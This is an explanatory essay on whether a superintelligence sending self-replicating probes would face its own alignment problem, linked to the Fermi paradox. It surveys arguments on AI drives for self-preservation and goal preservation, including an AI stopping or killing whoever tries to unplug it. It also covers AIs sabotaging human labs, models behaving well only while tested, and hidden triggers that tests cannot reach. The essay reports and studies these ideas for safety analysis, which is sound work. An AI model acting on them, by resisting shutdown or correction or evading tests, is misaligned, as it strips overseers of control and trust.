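# Would an Expanding Superintelligence Face Its Own Alignment Problem?

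## The empty sky, self-replicating probes and the question of trust

Successor alignment is the problem of making sure that an agent pursues, and keeps pursuing, its builder's goals. Humans face this problem today when they train artificial intelligence. A superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, would face it too if it tried to spread through space. It could not steer its spacecraft from home over such great distances, so it would have to send out machines that think for themselves and build more of their kind. It would have to trust that these machines, and whatever they built in turn, would keep pursuing its goals. Any agent that a superintelligence builds to act for it is called a successor.

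Whether a superintelligence could trust its successors is mostly a question about minds and how to build them, but it also bears on astronomy. If such systems usually decided that they could not, and so chose not to expand, we would see no engineering in the sky, which matches what astronomers observe.

### The silence and the filter

The Milky Way has roughly a hundred billion stars, many of them billions of years older than the Sun, and nobody has found a trace of technology around any of the others. This puzzle is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, though the argument in its modern form came later. According to *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* (2016), Michael Hart seems to have been the first to publish it, in 1975. Hart reasoned that if intelligent beings lived elsewhere in the galaxy, they would have reached Earth by now, and since they are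 not here, they do not exist. According to the spaceflight blog Centauri Dreams, he saw nothing in the laws of physics to forbid travel between stars, and did not believe that every alien species would lack interest in Earth. David Brin later turned the second point into the principle that species will not all behave alike, and that only one needs to choose to spread.

In *The Great Filter* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson listed nine steps from dead matter to a civilisation that fills the visible universe: a suitable star system, a molecule that reproduces, simple cells, complex cells, sex, many-celled life, tool-using animals with big brains, humanity's present stage, and an explosion of colonies. The specialists who study each step have a plausible story about how it happens, but nothing around any visible star has completed all nine, so at least one of the stories must be wrong. The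 Great Filter is whatever step or steps stop almost all dead matter from becoming a civilisation that visibly spreads through space.

Humanity's prospects depend on where the filter lies. If the hard step was the origin of life, humanity has already passed it. If even a small share of the filter is still ahead, the prospects are poor. Hanson estimated the odds in *Beware Future Filters*, a November 2010 post on the blog Overcoming Bias. More than 10<sup>20</sup> stars are visible by telescope, and none has produced a visible interstellar civilisation, so the filter must cut the odds of a star producing one by a factor of at least 10<sup>20</sup>. If only a tenth of the filter, counted in powers of ten, is still to come, that is two of the twenty powers of ten, which leaves humanity at best a one in a hundred chance of becoming such a civilisation.

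A rogue AI looks like an obvious candidate for the part of the filter still to come. In a paper that Universe Today reported, Michael Garrett of the University of Manchester explored the idea that superintelligent AI is the filter that makes technical civilisations rare. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) cites the absence of civilisations spanning star systems or galaxies as support for this kind of filter, because it suggests that something halts civilisations within a few centuries of their emergence.

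But an AI able to destroy its makers ought to be able to spread in their place. This is the visibility objection: hostile AI cannot explain the empty sky, because the AI itself would expand and be seen. Hanson credited the point to Katja Grace, who had just finished an undergraduate thesis on the filter. Grace's main result, which *anthropic principles agree on bigger future filters* (2010) summarises, was that several competing methods of reasoning from one's own existence all make the steps still ahead look harder than they otherwise would. Naturally one then asks which disasters could be hiding among those steps. A powerful AI that made a visible mark on the universe could not, Hanson wrote, since "we'd see the paperclips out there". (The paperclips come from a stock example in the field, an AI that turns everything within reach into paperclips because that is the only goal it has.)

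A similar passing remark by Hanson prompted Gregory Lewis to spell out the argument in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*. If the filter lies ahead and hostile AI makes up much of it, then many civilisations have got as far as humanity has and been destroyed by their own machines. Those machines should now be visibly spreading across the universe, or should already have reached us and wiped us out. Neither has happened. Lewis also noticed that the more confident someone is that the filter lies ahead, the less they should fear hostile AI in particular, and vice versa.

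All of this assumes that the AI would expand. A commenter in the forum thread *Note that AI is certainly not a great filter* gave the usual reason. The universe has a limited stock of free energy, and almost any goal is easier to reach with more of it, so almost any AI that could build self-replicating machines would quickly expand to collect it. Lewis's post appeared on the forum LessWrong in December 2012 as *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, and one reply pointed out that an AI whose goals did not require resources from outside its own solar system would leave nothing for us to see. An AI that could use the resources of distant stars might also decide not to send machines to collect them, because it feared its own successors.

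### Probes that build probes

A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from local material and sends them on. The idea grew out of the mathematician John von Neumann's work on machines that reproduce, and many writers call such a craft a von Neumann probe. Hart had thought mainly of living colonists. *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* points out that Hart's paper mentions robots in only one sentence, as possible crew for ships full of frozen embryos. Frank Tipler put the machines at the centre in 1980. He proposed a constructor with roughly human intelligence that could build anything, including itself. The builders pay for a few probes, enough to be sure that one of them succeeds in copying itself in another system. After that, in Tipler's words, the probes go on to the other stars "with no further expense to the original species".

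If every probe makes two copies, the thirty-seventh generation outnumbers the stars of the Milky Way. The time needed to reach them all therefore depends on how fast the probes fly and how long they stop, and published estimates vary widely. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) gives Hart's range as 650,000 to 2 million years at a tenth of the speed of light. For Tipler, *Cosmological thinking* (2010) gives about 200 million years at the same speed, and Centauri Dreams gives 300 million. A nonstop flight across the galaxy at that speed would take only a million years, so nearly all of Tipler's total must be time that probes spend at stops or on indirect routes. The astronomer Jason Wright has calculated that even probes no faster than the Voyager spacecraft could reach every star within 2 billion years. The galaxy is more than 10 billion years old, so they would have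 had plenty of time.

Such probes make the silence harder to explain because many of the usual explanations don't apply to them. Living travellers age on the way and need a habitable destination, whereas a machine can manage with rock and starlight. The makers don't have to survive, or even stay interested, once the first few copies are on their way. Ellery (2025) observes in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* that the expansion continues as long as probes replicate faster than they fail, and thinks that large versions of these machines are already close to what human engineers could build.

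Tipler suggested that the same reasoning should hold for the universe as a whole, but never wrote down a calculation that allowed for cosmic expansion. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, supplies a deliberately bare one. It has three inputs: how often a galaxy gives rise to a wave of probes, how fast the waves travel, and how early in cosmic history the first could have set out. The fraction of galaxies that the waves have overrun by today is then

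*f* = 1 − exp(−*A* − *B*)

where *A* is the expected number of waves that start inside a given galaxy and *B* is the expected number from elsewhere that have had time to get there. *B* grows with the cube of the speed, because a faster wave sweeps out a larger sphere. If waves could start 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and travel at a tenth of the speed of light, half of all galaxies are gone by now provided that about one galaxy in a million has launched one. Raise the speed tenfold, to nearly that of light, and the cube turns one in a million into one in a billion.

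Kipping left out, on purpose, any chance that the probes might change along the way. Every probe in the model simply carries on.

### Out of reach

No signal travels faster than light. Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, is 4.2 light years away, so a probe there that asked for instructions would wait about eight and a half years for an answer. At a star 1,000 light years away, the wait would be 2,000 years. The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so a question from the far side would take about 100,000 years to arrive, and the reply would take just as long.

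Correcting a mistake takes even longer. Suppose a probe 1,000 light years from home starts to misbehave. The news takes 1,000 years to get back, and a ship sent at once at a tenth of the speed of light takes another 10,000 years to arrive. If each generation of probes takes 40 years to reach the next star and 100 years to build its copies (both numbers are illustrative), the faulty probe's descendants will be nearly eighty generations further on by then. So the probes have to mine and build in places that nobody at home has seen, and decide for themselves how to respond to anything unexpected, including someone else's probes.

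Hanson expected this isolation to make the different parts of an expansion drift apart in culture, language and bodily form, without faster-than-light travel to keep them in line. They would diverge much less in ways that put them at a disadvantage against competitors. Hanson also predicted that some of humanity's descendants would "fear competition from colonists" and prefer that nobody went. Hanson thought the expansion would happen anyway, because in a society whose members can act on different opinions, someone will still go. A superintelligence that has its home system to itself may not be such a society, so if it decides against launching probes, there may be no dissenter to launch them instead.

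### What it might send

How much trust the superintelligence needs depends on what it puts in the probe.

An expanding superintelligence could send an exact copy of itself, with the same code, memories and final goals, which are the things it wants for their own sake. A digit might flip during the copying or the voyage, but the copy can look for such damage by checking itself against a stored record of the original. A less obvious problem is that some goals, such as "that I survive", refer to the agent that has them. Philosophers call these goals indexical. Two perfect copies that share an indexical goal can still want incompatible things, because "I" refers to a different machine in each.

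An adapted copy has the original's goals in a mind that differs in other ways. Hanson imagined probes of less than a kilogram, and a mind might have to be cut down a good deal to fit into one. It might also need skills that its builder never used. Because the copy and the original differ by design, comparing them is not enough to tell the builder whether the goals changed. Even an exact copy would no longer be exact after ten thousand years of learning from its surroundings.

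The superintelligence could instead send a mind more capable than its own. It could not predict everything such a mind would do, because if it could, it would have little need for the more capable mind. Its confidence would have to come from something other than prediction, such as a proof about the design. Humans trying to build a superintelligence are in much the same position.

Arguments about trust often depend on whether a superintelligence sends out exact copies of itself, new designs or smarter minds. Error-correcting codes can protect an exact copy from damage, but they don't help with a new design. A theorem about the limits of verifying a smarter mind doesn't apply to a superintelligence that sends only exact copies.

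### The deterrence argument

A deviant probe is one whose goals no longer match those of the superintelligence that started the expansion. The deterrence argument is that the prospect of deviant probes keeps superintelligences from expanding. *Cosmological thinking* describes an earlier version by Carl Sagan and William Newman, who held that any species clever enough to build self-replicating probes would see the danger in them. The deterrence argument replaces the species with a superintelligence.

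1. Expansion needs autonomous successors. The evidence is physical, and the signal delays supply most of it. They leave open how clever a probe has to be, and a dim one might be easier to trust.

2. The successors' goals might diverge from those of the superintelligence. Three kinds of evidence bear on this. Mathematical proofs concern what an agent can establish about a successor before switching it on, and calculations and simulations show how quickly errors build up over many generations of copying. Experiments with present AI systems can test whether goals survive training and modification in practice.

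3. Divergent successors would be rivals. Here the evidence is mainly philosophical argument, about whether agents with different goals must compete for the same matter and energy or could ignore each other, or trade. Simulations of probes that prey on other probes add a little.

4. The superintelligence foresees this. Philosophical argument matters most again, this time about what an agent with goals has reason to protect. Experiments can add some evidence on whether present AI systems reason in this way.

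5. So it stays at home. This is a decision, and models of the decision are the natural evidence. They have to weigh what the probes would bring in against the harm that deviant ones could do, and to ask whether loyal probes could police the rest.

6. So the sky is empty. The evidence is observation, which the argument has to share with rival explanations of the silence, such as that life almost never begins. To account for the silence by itself, deterrence would have to work on practically every superintelligence that ever arose. On Kipping's figures, one exception per million galaxies, with probes at a tenth of the speed of light, would have been enough to overrun half the universe by now.

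## Arguments that a superintelligence would fear its own probes

### Sagan and Newman against Tipler

In 1983 Carl Sagan and William Newman answered Tipler in "The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence", which astronomers still call "Sagan's Response", according to Universe Today's *Why would an alien civilization send out von Neumann probes*. Tipler had concluded from the absence of probes that nobody was out there to send them. Sagan and Newman agreed that no probes had turned up, but thought this was because civilizations able to build them had the sense not to.

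Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, recounts the argument that a wise and cautious civilisation would never build self-replicating probes, for fear of mutation. Probes that copy themselves across a galaxy would eventually produce a copy that turns on the home world, or one that ignores any limit its makers set on its reproduction. The second kind of mutant would multiply until it had turned all the matter in the galaxy into probes.

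Tipler had already conceded the danger in the paper his critics were attacking. He answered that engineers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead and design a probe so that a badly copied one never starts up. Wiley suggests that a simple checksum might be enough. He also accuses the critics of a hidden prejudice, because they grant for the sake of argument that machines can think, then imagine probes not intelligent enough to notice that their own offspring are deranged. He proposes that if the cancer story sounds absurd when the explorers are a group of brilliant and wise humans, we should drop it for probes too.

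The test is a strong argument against the cancer story. It is weaker evidence that probes would stay loyal, because clever and well-meaning people who settle far from home come to want different things from the people who sent them, even when nothing malfunctions. A superintelligence could therefore be quite sure that its probes would stay sane and still worry about what they would want.

Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, judges that the debate of the early 1980s ended with no clear winner. Wiley's own figures, though, show how widespread voluntary restraint would have to be to keep probes from reaching the solar system. He estimates how many should have arrived by multiplying four numbers: the societies that have ever arisen in the galaxy, including colonies; the share of them that launch probes; the number of launches each one makes; and the fraction of the galaxy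 each launch reaches. At his lowest values (100,000 societies, one launch each and a hundredth of the galaxy covered), the expected number of probes here drops below one only if fewer than one society in a thousand launches them. At his highest values, the limit is one in 100 billion. Restraint that widespread would have to follow from something nearly all capable agents have in common, rather than from the temperament of a particular species.

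### Why an agent would guard its goals and itself

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will share certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be there unless someone deliberately counteracts them. The steps of his argument are easiest to follow in the transcript of a talk he gave in 2008, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009).

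The argument starts with a system that has a goal and picks the actions most likely to achieve it, whatever the goal is and however the system works inside. Once the system is powerful enough, it can rewrite its own software, and a rewrite affects everything it does from then on. A faster algorithm would help it permanently, but a slight shift in its goal would also be permanent, and the system has to judge that shift in advance, by the goal it has now. Omohundro imagines a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books, through a mutation or at an arsonist's suggestion. If the agent can foresee the change, it can also foresee its future self burning the library, which is a disaster by its present standards, so it refuses the change.

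In symbols, let *U* be the agent's present utility function, which is a score for every possible outcome, and let *V* be a different one that it could adopt. The agent scores both futures by *U*, because *U* is what it has when it decides. Then

E[*U* | keep *U*] ≥ E[*U* | switch to *V*]

where E stands for the expected value. An agent that aims at *V* will do no better by the standard of *U* than an equally able agent that aims at *U*. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* puts the conclusion strongly: a pure maximiser that can predict that some action will alter its utility function will never choose that action.

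The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this reason for keeping one's final goals "goal-content integrity". He made it part of a broader thesis that some means are useful for so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He limited it to final goals, since a sensible agent changes its subgoals as it learns.

Self-preservation follows from the same reasoning. In Omohundro's example, a chess robot can't play chess if someone unplugs it, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it even though nobody gave it a wish to live. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) takes the example further. If the robot believes that the roboticist will keep trying, it has a reason to stop the roboticist permanently, because nothing in a simple chess goal counts against murder. Bostrom's version is more general. An agent whose goal extends into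 the future can usually help achieve it by still existing then, so it has a reason to go on existing. He thought goal-content integrity was more basic than self-preservation for software that can change bodies and duplicate itself, because what matters to such an agent is that something with its goals carries on, even if it isn't the same machine.

The inequality above assumes that a goal affects the world only through what the agent does. Omohundro noticed that this can fail, because a utility function is also a physical thing, which takes up space and which others might be able to read. He gave three exceptions and Bostrom gave four, which overlap:

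- **Signalling.** Others may deal with an agent only if they can see that it wants to keep its promises for their own sake, so it has a reason to start wanting that. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with a harsher version, in which an agent takes on a taste for revenge, even costly revenge, and lets its enemies see it.
- **Other agents' preferences.** Someone else may care what the agent's goals are, and the agent may have a reason to please or to frustrate them.
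- **Goals about goals.** An agent might want to become the sort of agent that compassion moves. Omohundro's example is stranger: an agent whose utility is the length of time for which its stored utility function reads zero. Its best move is to overwrite the function.
- **Storage.** If part of a utility function is expensive to store and will probably never matter, the agent may do better to delete it.

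Omohundro called these cases odd, and they are for a machine alone in its home system, but they seem less odd for a probe. A mind cut down to fit a tiny probe might well be short of storage. A probe that meets someone else's probes has others to bargain with and perhaps to deter. If it adopts a desire for revenge to deter them, it must keep that desire after the danger has passed, or the threat would have been empty. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) attaches a similar condition to another of the drives: becoming more rational helps an agent with almost any goal, provided that other agents don't treat it worse as a result. So a probe could leave home loyal and later change its goals for reasons its builder would have accepted.

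It is less clear how strong these drives are. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that even if survival would help with many goals, it doesn't follow that agents will probably pursue it. An agent may have several final goals that conflict, and then we also need to know how it trades them off. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to ask what an agent with randomly selected desires would tend to choose. He found a bias towards preserving those desires and another towards choices that leave less to chance. The first supports Bostrom on goal-content integrity, but a bias only makes a choice more likely, and restraint would have to be almost universal to explain an empty galaxy.

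### Backups and rivals

If a superintelligence has both drives, a faithful probe serves both. It is a backup in case something destroys the original, and it will work for the same goals at a star the original could not manage from home. Bostrom concluded that a superintelligence without rivals would have a reason to expand under an extremely wide range of goals. Even one that cared only about its home planet could use the matter it gained to build defences around that planet.

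The same reasoning makes a deviant probe a serious problem. It will protect its altered goals, resist being switched off and seek resources. The resistance to changing goals that makes a loyal copy dependable would also make a disloyal one impossible to persuade. Bostrom raised this possibility too, although he gave it much less space. One reason he listed for why a superintelligence without rivals might leave some technology undeveloped was doubt about its own stability. It might avoid anything that could break it apart from within or make a breakup worse. Self-replicating probes seem a good example of such a technology, although he did not mention them there.

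How much the superintelligence has to fear depends on whether its goals are indexical, meaning that they refer to the superintelligence itself. Suppose that it wants there to be as many paperclips as possible, no matter who makes them. It can make 100 tonnes itself, or let a successor take it apart for materials and make 150. It should choose the successor, because its own survival matters only as a means to more paperclips. If it instead wants to make as many paperclips *itself*, it should refuse, because the successor's 150 tonnes would not count toward its goal. It would also compete for iron with any exact copy of itself from the start, since the copy would want to make the paperclips itself. The original could avoid this by replacing "itself" in the copy's goal with the original's name, but the copy would then no longer be exact, and the original would have to get the change right.

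If a superintelligence has no indexical goals, a deviant probe may also do less damage than it seems to. Suppose a superintelligence that wants paperclips sends a probe to a distant star, and the probe makes staples instead. The star would have produced no paperclips without the launch either, so at that point the superintelligence has lost only the resources it spent on the probe. Fear of deviant probes is therefore a reason for such an agent to stay at home only if they are likely to come back for the home system or to do something worse than waste the stars they take, such as filling them with something it actively hates.

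### Does rationality require keeping one's goals?

In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue against the idea that a rational agent must try to keep its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to whatever ends one has, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends well. Omohundro and Bostrom can rely only on means-rationality, since their argument is supposed to hold for agents with almost any ends. But Southan, Ward and Semler argue that giving up a goal does not violate means-rationality, because the agent never fails to take a means required by a goal it still has.

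Rhys Southan discussed an example in a forum thread about *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it. She drops the goal on Monday night, and on Tuesday she turns down a friend's offer of cake. She did nothing wrong on Monday, when there was no cake, and by Tuesday she no longer had the goal. The claim is only that it would not be irrational for an agent to abandon its goal. Southan accepts that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and he doesn't predict that AIs will abandon theirs.

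The replies in the thread are mostly sceptical. One reader adapts another of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, and she knows she will lose the goal after the first day unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. She doesn't press it. According to the paper, she is never irrational, but the reader argues that she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still has the goal then and is neglecting a means she knows is necessary to achieve it.

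The paper anticipates this reply and answers that a goal is a special kind of means. It argues that an agent can't fail at a goal by abandoning it while it still has that goal, since the failure always comes afterwards. That seems to miss what is wrong with Marian's decision. She wanted a blue wall, which is a state of the world that doesn't depend on what she will want tomorrow.

Other readers put the disagreement into symbols. Let *s<sub>t</sub>* be the state of the world at time *t* and *V<sub>t</sub>* the agent's values at that time, so that *V*<sub>0</sub> is what it values today. An agent could try to maximise either of these sums:

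- Σ *V*<sub>0</sub>(*s<sub>t</sub>*), which scores every future moment by today's values
- Σ *V<sub>t</sub>*(*s<sub>t</sub>*), which scores each moment by whatever values the agent has by then

An agent that maximises the sum with *V*<sub>0</sub> will guard its goals, while one that maximises the sum with *V<sub>t</sub>* has no reason to. A commenter observed that the second agent would want to switch immediately to a goal that is trivially easy to satisfy. Few people would bother to build such a machine. Southan denied that the argument applies only to such unusual agents, but found it plausible that real AIs will have self-protecting values because of how people build them. A thesis about *all* rational agents can't rely on how people build AIs.

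A superintelligence that builds a deviant probe hasn't given up its own goal. It still wants paperclips when the probe starts making staples, so it has the ordinary reason to avoid the loss. The argument depends on a gap in time, and the builder's case has none. The dispute matters because of what the builder can expect from the probe. If Southan, Ward and Semler are right that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals, the builder can't count on a very intelligent probe to hold on to its mission for ten thousand years simply because doing so is rational. The builder also has to make the probe care about keeping its goals, and has to get that right.

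### Salib's argument against self-improvement

None of this shows that a successor is likely to go wrong. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that it is likely to, at least when it is more capable than its builder. In his view, an AI that improved itself would face the same danger from the improved version as humans face from AI. This challenges the usual assumption among people who worry about AI that an AI able to improve itself will do so, since greater ability helps with any goal.

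He goes through the ways an AI might try to stay safe. Suppose a paperclip-making AI builds a stronger one and gives it the job of collecting steel. The new machine starts to dismantle the hardware that the old one runs on, and destroys its maker when the maker tries to stop it. The AI could instead give the stronger machine an exact copy of its own objective. But if that objective gives each machine credit only for the paperclips it makes itself, the AI has built a better competitor. Or the two could share one objective, the same piece of running code, so that whatever counts as success for one counts as success for the other.

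Salib thinks that even this fails because of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system in training learns to want something that merely went along with reward. In an experiment he cites, an AI learned to open locked chests in a setting that always had more chests than keys. When researchers put it in a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. In the same way, an AI rewarded for bending metal into paperclips may come to love bending, while its successor, trained on the same objective, may find casting more efficient and come to love that instead. The successor would make more paperclips, but its maker would regard it as a disaster. To avoid this, the AI would have to pass on what it really wants, which training has scattered across billions of parameters. It would first have to learn to read those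 parameters, which is the same problem humans have with AI.

Salib discusses exact copies only briefly, though this is the discussion that matters most for probes. Without new training, a copy can't misgeneralise afresh, but Salib has two other worries. The first is that large groups of agents often behave in ways that no member intended, as governments and corporations do. The second is that the AI's goals may refer to itself, which would make every copy a competitor. He expects such goals to be the norm, because training has to reward an AI for what that AI does. But every paperclip that earns a reward in training is one the AI made, so "I make paperclips" and "paperclips exist" fit the evidence equally well, and by Salib's own account of misgeneralisation the AI could learn either one. His case is therefore strong for a smarter successor but much weaker for a copy. It is stronger for a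 copy that keeps learning after launch, because learning from a new star system is a kind of further training.

Salib argues that an AI would still put its goals at risk if it improved itself by changing its own code instead of building a second machine. If the improved mind would want the wrong things, the AI should avoid becoming it just as it should avoid building it. Omohundro had likewise expected systems to think very carefully before modifying themselves. He also thought that an AI designed to recoil from changing its own code might build proxy agents to do that work, which would again leave it with a successor to fear. Self-modification also wouldn't solve the problem for a superintelligence that wants to expand to other stars, because it would still need a second mind there to act for it.

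Salib argues that whether an AI holds back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, seeing the risk in doing so, and aligning the result. There are six possible orders. In the three where the AI sees the risk before it can align a successor, it pauses until it has learned how. In the other three it never pauses, because it can already deal with the risk by the time it notices it. Salib expects seeing the risk to come first, then self-improvement, then alignment. An AI can't deliberately improve itself without understanding that a better version might act differently, so an AI that can improve itself can probably also see the risk. Alignment probably comes last because an AI that is both capable and aligned is only one of many kinds of capable AI, so the search for it will probably turn up dangerous designs first. Humans fit this pattern,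 since in 2024 most people could follow the argument for AI risk, a small number could push AI beyond the state of the art, and nobody had solved alignment. Salib predicted that AI progress would level off at about human ability, at least if the AIs had any influence over it.

That makes his argument hard to use in support of deterrence. The AI deciding whether to send probes is already a superintelligence. If it became one by improving itself, Salib's reasoning implies that it either learned to align its successors or took the risk without knowing how. In the first case it has little to fear from a probe, and in the second it might take such a risk again. A superintelligence afraid to send probes would therefore have to arise some other way, most likely by humans building it directly at that level. Salib allows for that case, but expects such an AI to solve alignment before humans do.

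### Gans's model

Several years earlier, the economist Gans had reached a similar conclusion in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). The paper models an AI whose only goal is paperclips and which could gather so much power that nothing is left for anyone else. It gives conditions under which this catastrophe happens and shows that, with some designs for self-improvement, the AI holds itself back.

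Salib says the argument depends on assuming that the AI can improve only by creating secondary AIs that specialise in accumulating power, and that it can't solve the alignment problem. Once built, a specialist would be stronger than the AI that made it and would take resources for its own purpose, which isn't making paperclips. The paperclip AI couldn't prevent this, so it would expect to end up with fewer resources than it has now. It would therefore never build the specialist, and without one it would never become powerful enough to threaten everybody else. Humans would be protected because the AI would face the same problem controlling a specialist that they face controlling the AI.

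The result depends heavily on whether alignment is assumed to be impossible or only very unlikely. In a toy calculation, much cruder than Gans's model, an AI owns one star's worth of resources. A successor could win it the hundred billion stars of the Milky Way, and stays loyal with probability *q*. If the successor turns disloyal, the AI loses everything. An AI that values resources in proportion to their amount should build the successor whenever *q* × 100 billion is greater than 1. If alignment is impossible, *q* is zero and the AI never builds. If the chance of loyalty is one in a billion, the gamble's expected value is a hundred times what the AI has now, so it builds. An AI less willing to take risks might decide differently.

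The other assumption limits how far the model applies to probes. The worry applies to a probe that carries a narrow mind whose only job is to seize resources, since that is fairly close to Gans's specialist, but not to one that carries a copy of the paperclip AI, which wants paperclips from the start. Salib, who admires the paper, calls its assumptions contestable and cites a review of that year's AI safety research that found them highly debatable.

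### Cautious agents and reckless ones

Even if every AI would rather hold back, competition might push them on. Salib takes this seriously because competition may be why humans keep improving AI despite the risks. He suggests that the situation may be a stag hunt, a game in which each player is content to hold back if everyone else does, but doesn't want to be the only one. AIs might coordinate better than humans. They could show each other their code, and an AI facing an exact copy of itself could work out much of what the copy was planning. There might also be very few of them, or only one. Salib even imagines AIs sabotaging human laboratories, by corrupting data and planting bugs, to stop anyone else from building the systems they fear.

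Hardly any of this works between stars. Two superintelligences a thousand light years apart would have to wait a thousand years for each other's code to arrive before they could inspect it, and neither may know that the other exists. A superintelligence that takes the risk of sending probes ends up with machines around a great many stars, whether or not it keeps control of them, while one that stays at home has only its own star. The machines would be spread across the sky that astronomers search, no matter how many cautious superintelligences stayed at home.

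A superintelligence that launches no probes avoids the risk of its own probes deviating, but it remains exposed to those of a more reckless neighbour. It also gives up the early warning and outlying defences that expansion would have provided. If it thinks such neighbours are likely, its fear of deviant probes becomes a reason to send loyal ones first, provided it can make them loyal.

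## Arguments that copies of itself would be cheap to align

Whether a superintelligence can make its probes loyal depends partly on how closely its position resembles that of humans building AI. Salib thinks the resemblance is close. The opposing view is that a superintelligence is far more skilled than any human designer and can also copy its goals without describing them, inspect its own workings, test copies of itself in simulation, and take as long as it likes, none of which human designers can do.

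### Advantages over human designers

Human developers can't copy their values into a machine. They have to describe what they want, or reward behaviour that seems to match it, and the machine may learn something else. A superintelligence that copies its own software skips that step. The file contains its goals, so the copy gets them even if no one knows where in the file they are. Salib's worry about unreadable parameters therefore doesn't apply to exact copies.

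Copying a whole mind also preserves more than a written description could. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) conclude that an institution run by AI systems could feasibly keep pursuing the same values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. Part of their case is that written records leave gaps. Nobody can work out what the Bible's writers would have thought about dilemmas that new technology has created, because they didn't write down enough of their views. Digital error correction can keep a stored mind intact, so a probe could wake it a million years later and ask it about a new case.

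This advantage shrinks when the file has to change. Suppose the superintelligence is a large neural network and the probe can store only a tenth of it. The smaller version needs different parameters (the numbers that determine how a network behaves), and the superintelligence has to check that they produce the same goals. To do that, it needs to understand how its own parameters produce its goals.

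A superintelligence may be able to find out what its copies want by studying their networks. Finnveden and colleagues point to a team at OpenAI that worked out in detail what a small part of one network does. Humans couldn't do this for every part of a large network, but AI systems could. In a rough calculation, using numbers they say are made up, a human-level model takes 50 days to understand 50,000 parameters. At that rate, understanding a mind with a trillion parameters would take a billion days, or about a year for 2.7 million copies working in parallel. A superintelligence that could use the energy of a star would have ample computing power for this. Combining the results to learn what the whole mind wants could take longer.

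*Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?* quotes Omohundro's reason for expecting an AI to do this. If its goals are only implicit in a complicated program, they probably won't survive changes to the program, so the AI has a reason to make them explicit first. The page also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In his forecast, an AI first improves itself haphazardly, and its values may drift until it can guarantee the results of its changes, when they freeze for good. Any drift before then is a loss to the AI's makers and its earlier versions, but the resulting superintelligence doesn't need to undo it, because it only needs its probes to share its current goals.

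Testing a copy would also be easier. Humans who test a capable AI worry that it will recognise the test and behave well until the test is over. Finnveden and colleagues think this is less of a problem when the tester is as clever as the mind it is testing, since the tester can spot any clue that would give the test away. With good enough tools for reading minds, the tester could even edit the copy's beliefs to make it certain the situation is real.

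Some situations are impossible to stage in a test. Anyone can check that two primes multiply to give a particular number, but if that number is large enough, nobody can work out the primes from it. A mind that planned to misbehave only when it saw the factors of one such number would pass every test, because the tester couldn't produce the trigger. For a probe, a more natural example is a thousand years at a real star, which would take a huge amount of computation to simulate in full. An exact copy would have such a plan at launch only if the original had it too, and the original would presumably know, so the danger is greater with a new design.

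A superintelligence with no rivals in its home system can wait until it is satisfied that its copies are aligned, unlike today's AI companies, which compete with one another. If probes need 650,000 years to fill the galaxy, the low end of Hart's range, another thousand years of checking adds about 0.15 per cent to that time.

The last advantage is skill at alignment research. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues that AI systems roughly as capable as humans could do far more of this research in a few months than the whole field has done so far. They might start with a successor only slightly more capable than themselves, which they could still trust. A superintelligence ought to be even better at alignment research than these systems.

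### Yudkowsky and Soares on AIs that repair themselves

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, because its makers wouldn't know how to give it the goals they intended. If alignment is that hard, an AI should have trouble with it too. The book's story is consistent with this, since its fictional AI, Sable, becomes dangerous before it has solved its own alignment problem.

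Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect AIs to remain stuck there. In the book's online supplement, on a page called *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, they grant that current AIs understand their own parameters no better than humans understand their own neurons. But they think an AI may eventually become smart enough to read and edit its parameters. Or an AI that humans trained by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting parameters bit by bit to improve performance, may figure out how to build a much more comprehensible AI. The second route is still risky, because the opaque AI has to get its goals into the comprehensible one.

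Their main point is that an AI will fix whatever it considers a flaw by its current standards. An AI with something like human curiosity might prefer not to have that impulse, and replace it with a calculation of what new information is worth. They mean this as a warning about human values, but it also affects when a superintelligence should launch copies of itself. On another page of the supplement, *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, they write that small twists in the thoughts of a young self-modifying AI could determine which of its preferences prevail. Two copies launched before that process has finished could therefore end up with different goals, even if both were copied without error. If a superintelligence can tell when it has finished reflecting, it would do well to wait until then before launching anything.

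They also give a reason to think that copies are easier to align than a new mind. In their view, changing an AI's goals from completely alien ones to ones compatible with human flourishing may be about as hard as building a human-friendly AI from scratch. A superintelligence doesn't have to make that kind of change in its copies, because they start with the right goals and only have to keep them.

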